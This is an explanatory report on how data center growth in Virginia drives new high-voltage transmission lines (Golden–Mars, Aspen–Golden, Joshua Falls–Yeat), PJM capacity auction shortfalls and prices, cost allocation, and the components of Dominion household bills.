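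PJM then asks developers for solutions. PJM's chief executive described the process in a July letter to people who had written about a proposed line (Mills, 2026). In the 2024 round, PJM received 94 proposals and put them all through the same technical analysis. An independent consultant assessed their risks. PJM's board approves the winning projects, and each developer signs an agreement with construction milestones.

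The board's approval doesn't give a developer the right to build. In Virginia, lines above 115 kilovolts (kV) usually need a certificate from the State Corporation Commission (SCC), according to its *Transmission Line Projects*. Justice Teresa Chafin explained the legal test in a Virginia Supreme Court opinion in *Lansdowne Conservancy v. State Corporation Commission* (Chafin, 2026). For a line of 138 kV or more, the SCC must find that the line is needed and must check the utility's modeling for itself. It must also find that the route will "avoid or reasonably minimize" harm to scenery, historic sites and the environment, as far as is reasonably practicable, though Chafin noted that minimizing harm does not mean eliminating it.

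Counties have limited say over transmission lines. If a county asks, the SCC must consider the costs and benefits of burying the line, as well as the county's comprehensive plan, which sets out how it wants to use its land. The SCC must consider the plan with some care but doesn't have to follow it. Once the SCC approves a line, the law treats local zoning rules as satisfied, so a county that approves a data center can't use zoning to stop the transmission line that follows.

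### Short lines and regional lines

Chafin's opinion upheld two Loudoun projects with different purposes. Dominion proposed Apollo–Twin Creeks, about 1.9 miles of 230 kV line and several substations, to serve three data center customers. Dominion said the project would also help with reliability and general growth in the area, and the SCC's staff agreed, but there would be little reason to build it without those three customers.

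Aspen–Golden brings more power into the area as a whole. It includes new substations and about nine miles of 500 kV and 230 kV lines in or near Data Center Alley. PJM's model showed that without it, 21 pieces of equipment would exceed their limits in summer 2028. The SCC's staff checked the model, confirmed the overloads, and confirmed that the project would fix them. Dominion attributed the need to rising demand in eastern Loudoun rather than to any particular customer.

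The SCC drew a similar distinction in July 2026, when it told Dominion to develop a policy that makes large new customers pay directly for "direct connect" facilities, according to Dorsey's *August 2026 Energy Law Month in Review* (2026). DiGangi's *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers* (2026) reported that the commission left open whether the policy should also cover equipment further upstream.

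| Project | Voltage and length | Main purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo–Twin Creeks | 230 kV, 1.9 miles | Connects three data centers | Approved and upheld in court; due September 2028 |
| Aspen–Golden | 500 and 230 kV, 9 miles | Brings power into eastern Loudoun | Approved and upheld in court; due June 2028 |
| Golden–Mars | 500 and 230 kV, 8.3 miles as first proposed | Completes the Loudoun loop | Approved in June 2026; a resident has appealed |
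| Joshua Falls–Yeat | 765 kV, about 115 miles | Brings power north across central Virginia | SCC decision expected in mid-2027 |
| MARL | 500 kV, 107.5 miles | Brings power from Pennsylvania to Virginia | West Virginia regulators held hearings in October 2026 |

### Golden–Mars

Golden–Mars is the last of three projects that form what Dominion calls a "reliability loop" in Loudoun. The SCC approved Mars–Wishing Star in April 2023 and Aspen–Golden in February 2025. Dominion applied to build Golden–Mars a month later, in its *Application of Virginia Electric and Power Company* (2025). The Golden–Mars 500 kV line could carry about 4.4 GW in summer, more than all of Dominion's data centers drew at the 2025 peak, but operators would normally keep it well below that limit in case another line failed.

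Dominion told the SCC that the project would prevent violations starting in the summer of 2028, which it blamed on "significant increases in electrical demand". For a 1.9-mile side line in the same application, the company wanted room for extra wires because it expected to build one or more substations for future data centers. After the SCC approved the project, Dominion said it was critical to regional reliability and to "supporting data centers under development", according to News From The States' *SCC approves Loudoun transmission line, nixes undergrounding; final route to be determined* (2026).

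Residents of Loudoun Valley Estates, a neighborhood in the line's path, campaigned to have Dominion bury it. Nearly 600 people signed up to testify, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Golden to Mars Transmission Line Hearing Delayed, Comment Period Extended*. On April 9, 2026, the SCC approved an overhead line and chose Route 4 from Dominion's six options. Much of that route runs through the Broad Run floodplain, where homes can't be built, and no house stands within 100 feet of its center line. But the route also crosses school property near Rock Ridge High School and Rosa Lee Carter Elementary, so Dominion needed the Loudoun County School Board's consent.

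The school board, which had already voted against overhead lines on its land, did not consent. On June 29 the SCC approved Route 3A instead, though it had called that route inferior to Route 4 "by almost every objective measure", according to Blue Ridge Leader's *SCC Approves Route 3A for Golden-Mars Transmission Line Project*. Route 3A is longer than Route 4, affects more homes and needs more new land. The SCC refused to give the board until mid-August to reconsider because it thought further delay would put the power supply at risk.

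Heckt (2026), in *Subramanyam questions Loudoun transmission line route process*, reported in November that Vicky Hu, a resident on Route 3A, had appealed to the Virginia Supreme Court. Suhas Subramanyam, the area's Democratic congressman, wrote to the SCC in October suggesting three other routes, along Route 606 or west of the runways at Dulles airport. Some of that land belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). He said officials had told him federal agencies would probably refuse, but that NOAA's head had no technical objection when they met in July. The Federal Aviation Administration is studying another route, submitted by Dominion, that could cross between two runways. These alternatives may still be workable, but the SCC has closed its case, and Dominion says it needs the line by June 2028.

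### Valley Link and other regional lines

Joshua Falls–Yeat is a much larger project. Valley Link, a joint venture of Dominion, FirstEnergy Transmission and Transource, is developing it. Global Transmission's *Culpeper County residents also oppose 765 kV Valley Link project* puts the cost at $1 billion. The line would run from Campbell County, near Lynchburg, to Culpeper County, on the southern edge of Northern Virginia. At 765 kV, it would have a higher voltage than any line in Dominion's territory. With the same wire and load, a 765 kV line loses less than half as much power as a 500 kV line.

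The route has changed a lot since PJM chose the project. The original proposal, PJM's *Joshua Falls*, was for a 138.5-mile line. Mills wrote that this version ran beside existing power lines, but that Valley Link's routing study found it harder to build than a route over mostly new land. Valley Link moved the northern substation to Culpeper, which cut the cost by about $260 million. PJM accepted the change because the new version still fixed the original violations. The change was worse for landowners who had no power line before, though Mills wrote that the new site was better on overall impact.

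Valley Link's *Joshua Falls to Yeat Transmission Line Project* lists a planned SCC application in the third quarter of 2026, approval between April and September 2027, and construction starting in late 2028. Mountain Media News reported that the company revised its routes after public meetings, leaving fewer homes within 500 feet of the line. It also found objections in all nine counties the line might cross.

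A companion project, Valley North, would add a line about 260 miles long (Appalachian Power, *Valley Link to strengthen grid as Appalachian energy demand surges*, 2026). MARL, a separate project, would run almost 59 miles through West Virginia (Carlson, *PSC hearings on MARL project begin Monday in Capital City*, 2026). At hearings there in October, two of the state's three utility commissioners questioned the need for the line (The Intermountain, *PSC questions impacts of grid expansion*, 2026). Meeting Virginia's demand therefore also depends on regulators in other states, who have less reason to accept towers for it.

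### Are data centers the cause?

The companies behind the regional lines tend to explain the need for them in broad terms. Mills attributed the need for Joshua Falls–Yeat to "intensive load growth" and did not mention data centers. Valley Link lists data centers among the line's customers, along with homes, schools, hospitals and factories. It also says the line would help connect renewable energy, storage and new nuclear plants. Appalachian Power attributes growth in its region to technology, agriculture, healthcare, manufacturing and logistics.

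These lists are accurate about who would use the lines, but they are a poor guide to why demand is growing. Data centers account for essentially all of the growth. PJM forecasts that the Dominion zone's summer peak will grow 5.4% a year, which would add 16 to 17 GW over ten years, and that data center demand in the zone will rise by about 17 GW between 2026 and 2036. Other customers' peak demand would stay roughly flat, as more efficient appliances and buildings offset new homes and electric cars.

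The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that opposes the Joshua Falls–Yeat line, argues in *An Electric Super-Highway Through the Piedmont* (2026) that the line's purpose is to deliver power to Northern Virginia's data centers. The group has an interest in describing the line this way, but PJM's forecast supports the claim, because it lists no additional data center demand in the part of Virginia that Appalachian Power serves, where the line would begin. The group also expects more lines north from Culpeper.

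Closing power plants can also create a need for transmission, because replacement power has to come from elsewhere, but closures explain little of Virginia's recent need. Plants totaling 80 MW closed in the state in 2025, while PJM expects data center demand in the Dominion zone to grow by more than 1,500 MW in 2026. Earlier closures, or closures in neighboring states, could matter more for lines that carry power over long distances.

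Without the growth in data centers, Loudoun would almost certainly not need its new 500 kV loop this decade. It is a little less clear that data centers are the reason for Joshua Falls–Yeat, because a line that long also changes how power flows across several states and could help new power plants connect. But PJM probably would not have chosen a project this large for a zone where peak demand was flat.

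### Homes, schools, churches and farms

Perry said transmission lines threaten four kinds of place. The SCC's record supports her most clearly on homes. On Route 3A, Dominion would put a 165-foot steel pole in the middle of Hu's backyard and cut down the surrounding trees. The commission said using this route would be "regrettable." Hu and her neighbors also fear their houses will lose value.

The SCC preferred Route 4, which would have put the line on school land near two schools, and only the school board's refusal stopped it. The SCC then approved Route 3A, which runs through people's yards. Perry released her bill more than three months after that approval, when the line was mainly a threat to homes rather than schools.

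There is less evidence about churches. On Aspen–Golden, the SCC approved small changes to Dominion's route to accommodate landowners, and one of these changes is named after a community church. According to the SCC's hearing examiner, the underground alternative that Loudoun County supported would have crossed beneath the land of a historic church and its cemetery. Burying this line might therefore have been worse for a church than building it overhead.

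Farms are mainly at risk from the longer lines. According to the Piedmont Environmental Council, Joshua Falls–Yeat would need more than 400 towers and a cleared corridor 200 feet wide. A corridor that wide covers about 2,800 acres over 115 miles. Some of this is forest, which would stay cleared as long as the line stood. Farmers can usually still graze cattle or grow crops beneath a line, but they can't build a barn there and have to work around the towers. The SCC has not approved a route, so the effect on farms is not yet settled.

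Not every new line fits Perry's description. Dominion designed the Aspen–Golden route to follow existing roads and pass through commercial and industrial land, and it avoids several residential neighborhoods. But its poles can be as tall as 195 feet, and at least two would probably stand in an area where the county holds an easement to protect the view of Belmont Manor, a historic house. The court allowed this partly because the easement permits utility equipment. SCC approval means the commission found the harm acceptable given the need and the alternatives, so it doesn't contradict Perry's complaint.

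### Easements and compulsory purchase

To build a transmission line, a utility usually buys an easement, a permanent right to build and maintain the line and to keep a strip of land clear of trees and buildings. The owner keeps the land. If the owner refuses to sell the easement, a utility with SCC approval can usually go to court and take it by eminent domain, in return for compensation.

Golden–Mars mostly needs new strips of land 100 to 150 feet wide. For the side line that would serve substations for data centers that don't exist yet, Dominion asked the SCC to let it buy up to 160 feet from willing owners. It promised not to use eminent domain for more than the 100 feet the proposed line needed. Any extra width that owners sell would make it easier to add more lines later.

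Dominion can use compulsory purchase against households, but it could not take the school board's land without the board's consent, and NOAA's land would require federal permission. When public landowners refuse, a route can end up on private land even if the SCC thinks the public land is the better choice, as happened to Hu.

### Could Dominion bury the lines?

Burying a line would remove the towers, but at 500 kV it is expensive and difficult. For Aspen–Golden, Loudoun County hired the engineering firm RLC to design an alternative with three miles underground. RLC estimated that it would cost $1.112 billion, $423 million more than Dominion's overhead design, or about $140 million extra for each buried mile. Other witnesses thought it could cost much more. For Golden–Mars, Dominion estimated that an overhead line would cost $513 million, while a county witness estimated that a partly buried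 one would cost up to $1.5 billion.

The $423 million is small next to the about $30 billion cost of a gigawatt-scale data center, which helps the Piedmont Environmental Council's argument that data center companies should pay to bury lines where necessary. But the SCC objected to more than the cost. The hearing examiner on Aspen–Golden found that nobody in the United States had ever buried a project of that scope. Dominion would have had to dig through hard diabase rock and move existing utility lines, and might not have found enough specialized crews and equipment. On Golden–Mars, the SCC found no available sites for the stations where the line would go underground.

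Lower-voltage lines are easier to bury. The SCC approved an underground 230 kV line along Interstate 66 to Haymarket, in Prince William County. Dominion needed the line for an Amazon facility and other data center growth. *The Underground Saga Continues*, a post on the opinion blog Bacon's Rebellion, puts the cost at $170 million or more. Residents had first opposed the line altogether and then pushed for it to be buried, and a delegate sponsored legislation to require burial.

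In 2026, the General Assembly passed bills from two Loudoun Democrats, Senator Kannan Srinivasan and Delegate JJ Singh, for a pilot program to bury up to four transmission projects. Localities could share the extra cost of burying 500 kV lines. The SCC called this "a potential path forward in appropriate cases" but would not apply it to Golden–Mars, because the evidence did not show that burial was technically feasible. The program could help where the ground is softer and there is more time, but local taxpayers would pay part of the extra cost of burying lines that data centers made necessary.

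### The reliability argument

Dominion's main reply to opponents is that if the Loudoun loop isn't complete by the summer of 2028, overloads could damage equipment and cause outages across the region, and the company could violate mandatory standards. The risk of delay was a central reason for rejecting burial of the lines on both projects. On Aspen–Golden, the SCC's staff had independently confirmed the overloads, and neither Loudoun County nor the Lansdowne Conservancy, a property owners' association, challenged that work when they questioned the staff's witness.

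The argument is strong within its scope, because PJM's forecasts for the late 2020s are based mainly on firm contracts. An overload in Loudoun would also affect ordinary customers, including hospitals and households, which use the same network.

But the SCC's check takes demand as given. The SCC can confirm that a certain amount of data center demand would overload the existing lines without considering whether those data centers have to connect by 2028. Making new customers wait longer might have given Dominion time to try to bury the line or negotiate a better route, but the delay would have hurt those customers. It also wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because demand from existing data centers is still growing.

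### How much is Virginia spending on transmission?

PJM's 2025 regional plan includes about $7.16 billion of transmission projects in Virginia. PJM divides them into three categories:

- baseline projects, which fix violations of reliability standards: $5.44 billion
- supplemental projects, which utilities propose for other reasons, such as connecting customers or replacing old equipment: $1.54 billion
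- network projects, which connect new power plants or make room for other requests to use the grid: $0.18 billion

This total covers all of PJM's territory in Virginia but leaves out the part of the Dominion zone in North Carolina, so it is not quite a total for the zone. It covers only one year's plan, so it omits projects that PJM added earlier, such as Aspen–Golden. It counts projects by location rather than by who pays for them, and customers in other states may share the cost.

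Dominion's own plans are larger. Its utilities plan to spend about $29 billion on transmission and distribution through 2030, based on Utility Dive's figures. That includes local wires and spending in South Carolina, so the amount for high-voltage lines in Virginia must be lower.

PJM's report does not estimate how much of the spending is due to data centers. Data centers probably account for most of the $5.44 billion in baseline projects, because growing demand is a major cause of violations and almost all of the growth in the Dominion zone comes from data centers. Their share of the supplemental projects is harder to judge, because that category can include both a new substation for a data center and the replacement of a 50-year-old line that Dominion would have had to rebuild anyway.

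## Is there enough generation, and what does a shortage do to prices?

New transmission lines help only if power plants at the other end have electricity to spare. By PJM's own standard, the region does not have enough power plants. In its July 2026 auction, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of the capacity it wants for the year starting in June 2028, and it paid more than 11 times the 2024/25 price.

### Virginia's own supply

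Virginia uses more electricity than it generates and imports the rest from other parts of PJM. Power plants in the Dominion zone, and customers who promise to cut back in an emergency, sold 21,246 MW of capacity for 2028/29, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Under PJM's reserve rules, that is enough for a peak of about 22.6 GW. The zone's summer peak was already 23.9 GW in 2025, and at PJM's forecast growth rate it would be about 28 GW in 2028. By this rough estimate, the zone would then rely on plants elsewhere for more than 5 GW of its peak.

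Imports are not a problem in themselves. PJM's import count includes a significant amount of power from plants that Virginia's utilities own in other states, which their customers already pay for through regulated rates. Importing becomes risky when transmission lines are full or neighboring areas are also short of power. Wholesale energy prices in Virginia were above the PJM average in 2025. Delayed transmission upgrades also significantly affected the import limits that PJM used for the Dominion zone in the July auction.

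Gas plants produced 57% of the electricity generated in Virginia in 2025, nuclear plants 28%, solar farms 7% and coal plants less than 4%. In November 2025, the SCC approved another gas plant, Dominion's 944 MW project in Chesterfield County, near Richmond. Jones, a reporter for Virginia Scope, quoted Glen Besa of the local group Friends of Chesterfield, who said the plant would cost customers $4.5 billion, not counting decades of fuel. Besa also argued that the approval went against the Virginia Clean Economy Act, under which Dominion is supposed to phase out its gas and coal plants by 2045. PJM forecasts that data center demand in the Dominion zone will grow by about 1.7 GW a year, so the plant would cover less than seven months of that growth.

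Dominion's Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind farm, near Virginia Beach, is designed to produce about 2.6 GW in strong wind. It was more than half complete by mid-2025 and still on track that autumn, according to *Virginia* (2026), a page of headlines from the trade publication RTO Insider.

Developers have proposed far more than this. On August 3, 2026, projects in Virginia with signed grid connection agreements totaled 11.7 GW: 67 solar projects, 18 storage, four wind, three hybrid and two gas. PJM was studying another 45.4 GW, including 128 storage projects, 84 solar, 38 gas and three nuclear.

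These totals are a poor guide to what will be running in 2028. They measure maximum output, and solar farms produce nothing during a winter peak before sunrise. Batteries can help then, but only until they run out. Developers also abandon projects or finish them late. Across PJM, projects with agreements totaled 51 GW in August, yet the July auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing or planned ones.

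### How the capacity auction works

Power plants earn money in PJM's energy market for each megawatt-hour they produce. The capacity auction pays them separately for being available during a "delivery year", which runs from June to May. It works roughly like this:

1. PJM forecasts the peak and adds a reserve margin, which was 20% for 2028/29.
2. It gives each plant credit only for what it expects the plant to deliver when the grid is under most strain. A plant that can produce 100 MW might count as 80 MW.
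3. Some utilities arrange their own capacity outside the auction. For 2028/29 they committed 10.9 GW.
4. Other plant owners offer capacity at a price. PJM limits what existing plants can ask, because a few large owners could otherwise push the price up.
5. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. It compares them with a demand curve, on which the price it will pay rises as capacity gets scarcer.
6. Every plant that PJM accepts in an area receives the same price, however little its owner asked for. PJM charges the cost to utilities and other electricity suppliers.

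The amount PJM wants comes from the first two steps:

requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average credit

The requirement for 2028/29 is about 156 GW (166 GW × 1.20 × 0.783), so each extra gigawatt of forecast peak demand adds about 0.94 GW to it.

A small shortage is so expensive because every plant receives the same price. For example, plants in a region might offer 990 MW at $50 per megawatt-day or less, with the next plant priced at $300. If the region needs 980 MW, the price is $50 and the total cost is $49,000 a day. If it needs 1,000 MW, the price is $300 and the total cost is $300,000 a day. Demand is about 2% higher, but the bill is about six times as large, mostly because the plants that offered $50 or less now earn $300 too. PJM's sloping demand curve makes the real price jumps less abrupt.

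High prices are supposed to attract new plants, which bring the price down. PJM normally holds the auction three years ahead to leave time for construction, but it held the last one only about 23 months ahead. The price also lasts just one year, while a power plant takes decades to pay off. PJM itself has concluded that a one-year price commitment can't secure enough supply, according to a State of New Jersey report on the capacity market (2026).

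### Prices, the cap and the shortfall

The auction report gives prices and reserve margins for the whole region, including utilities that arrange their own capacity.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Cost at auction price | Reserve margin | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
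| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Virginia fared worse than most of the region in 2025/26, when the capacity price in the Dominion zone reached $444.26, according to Utility Dive. Dominion returned to the auction for that year after a period of arranging its own capacity, and PJM changed how it credits plants. These changes make the cost hard to compare with the year before.

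The jump led PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, to agree on a price cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175. The price has been at the cap in all three auctions since. In April 2026, federal regulators extended the cap and floor to limit price swings while PJM redesigns the market, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). The cap and floor cover four auctions in total, so the 2029/30 auction, which PJM scheduled for December 2026, is the last one unless regulators extend them again.

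PJM reran the July auction without the cap or floor. The price was $554.72 and the total cost was $13.3 billion higher, but the region got only 77 MW more capacity because owners had already offered nearly everything they had. In the short run, the cap saved customers billions of dollars and barely reduced supply. PJM cautions that owners might have made different offers without a cap. Over a longer period, a cap could discourage investors, though high prices have not brought in much new capacity so far.

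The region barely met its target for 2026/27. The American Public Power Association puts supply at 139 MW above the requirement when utilities outside the auction are included, while PJM's market monitor found a gap of about 210 MW, according to Utility Dive. The 2027/28 shortfall of about 6,500 MW was the first across the whole region. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) describes a "transition gap" in which demand has grown faster than developers can build generation.

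The auction for 2028/29 secured 3,733 MW more than the previous year's auction. Most of the increase came from PJM giving existing plants, especially gas plants, more credit and from more owners making offers, rather than from new equipment. The requirement rose by about 3,600 MW over the same period, so the gap between supply and the requirement hardly changed.

### What missing the target means

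PJM sets its reserve target so that operators should have to cut off customers because of a supply shortage on only one day in ten years, on average. A smaller reserve makes such days more likely, but it doesn't make a blackout certain in any given year. When PJM (2026) announced the July results, it said it would have to operate with "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk".

On July 2, 2026, demand across PJM reached a record 168.2 GW, according to Fortune (2026). That was about 2 GW more than the peak PJM used to set its requirement for 2028/29, even though two years of data center growth are still to come. Planners forecast the peak for typical summer weather, so an unusually hot day can use up part of the reserve.

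Before operators cut anyone off, they can buy emergency power from neighboring grids and call on customers who have agreed to use less. A federal order on July 14 also allowed PJM, as a last resort, to have backup generators run just before or during the most severe level of grid emergency (Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026)). If all this fails, utilities cut power to groups of customers, usually in turn.

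The shortfall also depends partly on forecast demand. Closing a 6,831 MW gap would take about 7.3 GW less peak demand, and PJM had included 21.5 GW of data centers in its forecast for the year. If about a third of that demand didn't appear, the region would meet its target. Something like this may already be happening. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities in PJM have cut their forecasts for large customers, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may now need to buy as little as 630 MW to fill the gap. The 6,831 MW figure is therefore a weak basis for predicting blackouts in 2028, though it had already helped keep prices at the cap.

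### How much of the cost comes from data centers?

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, looks for abuses and flaws in PJM's markets. It estimates the effect of data centers by rerunning each auction without their demand in the forecast and comparing the total cost with the actual result. The table combines these estimates with the data center demand in each forecast, which the company published in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The cost for 2025/26 is the company's four-year total minus the costs for the other three auctions.

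| Delivery year | Data center demand in the forecast | Cost due to data centers | Share of auction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7.9 GW | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 12.0 GW | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17.1 GW | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 21.5 GW | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost over the four auctions. Their share has fallen even though their demand has nearly tripled, probably because of the price cap. Once the price reaches the cap, more data centers can't raise it, while the cost in the rerun keeps rising for other reasons.

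About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was for data centers not yet built when PJM held the auction, according to Utility Dive. If a data center opens late or not at all, other customers could end up paying for the capacity PJM bought for it.

The estimates don't show how much extra other customers pay, because data centers pay for capacity too. Data centers make up about 13% of the forecast peak for 2028/29, so if they all open and pay in proportion to their demand, they would cover about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers would then pay about $4.2 billion more than in the rerun, rather than $6.3 billion. *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), a June memo from the market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, goes too far in describing the $23 billion total for the first three auctions as a cost "imposed on existing customers by data centers". Utilities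 that own plants or have long-term contracts are also partly protected from auction prices, and Dominion owns many plants.

Another weakness is that the rerun leaves supply unchanged. If data centers had never been in the forecast, prices would have been lower for years and owners might have closed more old plants, which would have pushed prices back up. The method could also assign a large cost to any big group of customers, such as all homes with electric heating, because removing any such group lowers prices when supply is tight. Singling out data centers is still reasonable because they account for so much of the recent growth in demand.

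A more fundamental objection is that PJM's rules caused much of the increase. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, rebuilt the model that PJM uses to set its reserve requirement and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI and energy, and its clients may prefer an explanation that doesn't blame data centers. But the rules clearly matter. PJM's decision to give gas plants more credit changed the supply for 2028/29 by several gigawatts. In a dispute over the 2025/26 auction, PJM (2024) calculated that rules the monitor had recommended would have raised the price to the cap.

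These explanations are compatible. Both a modeling error and a new data center would have cost much less in a market with plenty of spare capacity. Monitoring Analytics accepts that data centers did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs. In the rerun for 2028/29, capacity still costs about $10 billion, several times the total for 2024/25.

Capacity is also only part of the price of wholesale power. In the first half of 2026, the total cost in PJM averaged $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Energy accounted for about 61% of the increase and capacity for 34%. Energy averaged $155 per megawatt-hour in January, more than three times its April average. Monitoring Analytics attributed $11.11 of the $114.50 to data centers' effect on capacity prices. That estimate excludes any effect data centers had on energy and transmission costs, as Utility Dive points out, so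 their full effect on wholesale prices was probably larger.

### Making data centers bring new power

Around the start of 2026, the monitor told PJM to stop connecting new data centers, according to VPM News' *Virginia lawmakers have proposed a bevy of data center reform bills* (2026). This resembled the idea behind SB843, but the monitor was concerned about the lack of generation rather than the effect on communities.

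By June, the monitor had a detailed alternative. New data centers of 5 MW or more would sign 15-year contracts with new power plants in the same part of the grid, or buy capacity from such plants in a separate auction. The plants' output would have to match the data centers' demand hour by hour, so a solar farm would need batteries to qualify. A data center that did neither would have to accept power cuts when supply was short. PJM would take new data centers out of the main auction, so they would no longer raise the price for everyone else. Under the contracts, the data center and the plant owner would also bear the risk that either project wasn't built.

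Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from the costs of their data centers. Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, thinks they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Even if a company offers to pay for its own power, its demand can still raise the price others pay as long as that demand counts in the main auction.

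PJM chose a more limited plan, a one-time "backstop" purchase of new capacity. In January, the White House and the governors of PJM's states had called for a $15 billion purchase of new generation, paid for by data centers. PJM sent its proposal to federal regulators on July 31, with an initial target equal to the shortfall in the July auction. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM warned the plan would work only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts. The monitor objected to an earlier version because other PJM customers would have to pay if the expected data centers or power plants didn't materialize.

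The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) also had concerns about cost allocation. It approved only part of the plan, and PJM postponed the purchase just as it was about to start taking offers on September 30 (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). PJM has since revised the plan. If the purchase is as small as Jefferies thinks it could be, it will add less new capacity than the Chesterfield plant.

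In October, FERC also rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The monitor's proposal could face a similar challenge, although it is designed to avoid one by placing the duty on the utilities and other suppliers that serve data centers. The decision gives Virginia more reason to set its own conditions, since PJM can't easily do so.

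### Flexible demand

Data centers cause a shortage only in hours when supply is tight, so cutting their demand in those hours could help as much as building new plants. The Virginia Conservation Network reports that in 2026 Governor Spanberger signed matching bills, HB284 and SB371, that require the SCC to set up demand flexibility programs for data centers.

PJM expects data centers in the Dominion zone to draw 10.6 GW at the 2028 summer peak. If they could all cut their use by a quarter for a few hours, demand would fall by about 2.7 GW, more than a third of the reduction needed to close the region's shortfall. By comparison, demand response providers of all kinds in the zone sold only 755 MW in the July auction. But this flexibility will reduce capacity costs only if PJM can count on it. If data centers can decide on the day whether to take part, PJM will still have to buy capacity for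 their full demand.

A data center can cut its use of grid power by delaying work that isn't urgent, such as training an AI model, or by moving it to another region. Work for a hospital or a bank is harder to delay or move. Batteries can keep the data center computing for a few hours, and backup generators for much longer.

Virginia has permitted about 9,000 backup generators, most of which burn diesel. The legislature's research body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), played down their effect on air quality in 2024 because most operators said they ran the generators only for tests and short outages. That finding may not hold if data centers start running diesel generators to relieve the grid. Many of the generators are close together in Northern Virginia, and they would run at the same time, possibly on hot days when the air is already bad.

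HB284 originally included a ban on new diesel generators and other backup power that emits carbon. Another bill that Spanberger signed, HB507, limits the use of such generators. As introduced, it would have required data centers to use energy storage first and diesel only when the storage ran out. Batteries cost more than generators that operators already own, but they would let data centers help the grid without adding exhaust nearby.

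### On-site gas power

Some developers build a gas plant next to the data center. This can get the data center running before the utility has finished its power lines, and a data center that never draws on the grid adds nothing to PJM's capacity requirement. But if the data center uses the grid as a backup, the utility may still need enough plants and lines to serve it when the gas plant fails.

A one-gigawatt campus would need a gas plant slightly larger than Chesterfield's running almost constantly, plus spare units if it had no grid connection. Gas turbines and engines emit carbon dioxide and smog-forming nitrogen oxides, and residents near the campus would breathe more of the local pollution than those farther away. People at an NAACP event covered by RTO Insider raised this concern about large data centers, often with their own generation, in neighborhoods that already have too much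 pollution.

SB843's ban also covers on-site generation, so developers couldn't use private gas plants to get around a freeze on new grid connections. The ban would also block cleaner on-site power, such as solar panels with batteries, unless the final bill makes an exception.

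## How does a cost caused by a data center reach a household's bill?

Dominion first pays costs such as PJM's auction price or a 500 kV line, then recovers the money through a bill with more than a dozen parts. Whether a household pays a cost caused by a data center depends on which part of the bill the cost goes into and on the formula that divides that part among customers.

### The parts of a household bill

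The Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC) tracks a "typical" bill for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. For Dominion's customers, that bill was $149.92 on July 1, 2025, according to the SCC's *Status Report* (2025).

| Part of the bill | July 2025 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | $70.41 | Up $11.24 in January 2026, with another $2.36 due in January 2027 |
| Fuel | $29.68 | $37.65 since July 2026 |
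| Unpaid fuel costs from earlier years | $3.45 | New charge of about $2 likely from January 2027 |
| Transmission rider (T1) | $9.69 | Dominion asked for $11.79 from September 2025; up another $0.94 in September 2026 |
| Offshore wind rider | $8.63 | Dominion asked for $11.23 from September 2025 |
| Generation rider | $7.56 | No request pending in late 2025 |
| Local grid rider | $6.24 | No request pending in late 2025 |
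| Renewable energy certificates | $4.69 | Dominion asked for $7.68 from September 2025 |
| Solar projects and purchases | $3.67 | Dominion asked for $9.50 from May 2026 |
| Nuclear relicensing, coal ash, energy efficiency and rural broadband | $5.90 | Dominion asked for $8.00 in total by January 2026 |

The typical bill was $159.57 by October 2025, so the SCC must have granted nearly all of the increases Dominion wanted that September. The bill had passed $180 by July 2026, according to *New Dominion Rate Hikes Underscore Need for Reforms to Protect Virginia Families* (2026) by Clean Virginia, an advocacy group that often opposes Dominion. Base rates and fuel account for about $19 of the roughly $30 increase in a year.

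Base rates pay for the general business of a utility, including staff, maintenance, storm repairs, older power plants and local wires. The SCC reviews them every two years and sets a total that Dominion may collect, the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × investment not yet paid off)

Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over its life, and the return pays lenders and shareholders for the money they put in. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), which set base rates for 2026 and 2027, sets shareholders' return at 9.8%. Under a formula like this, a $1 billion line might cost customers about $100 million a year at first, and they would keep paying for decades.

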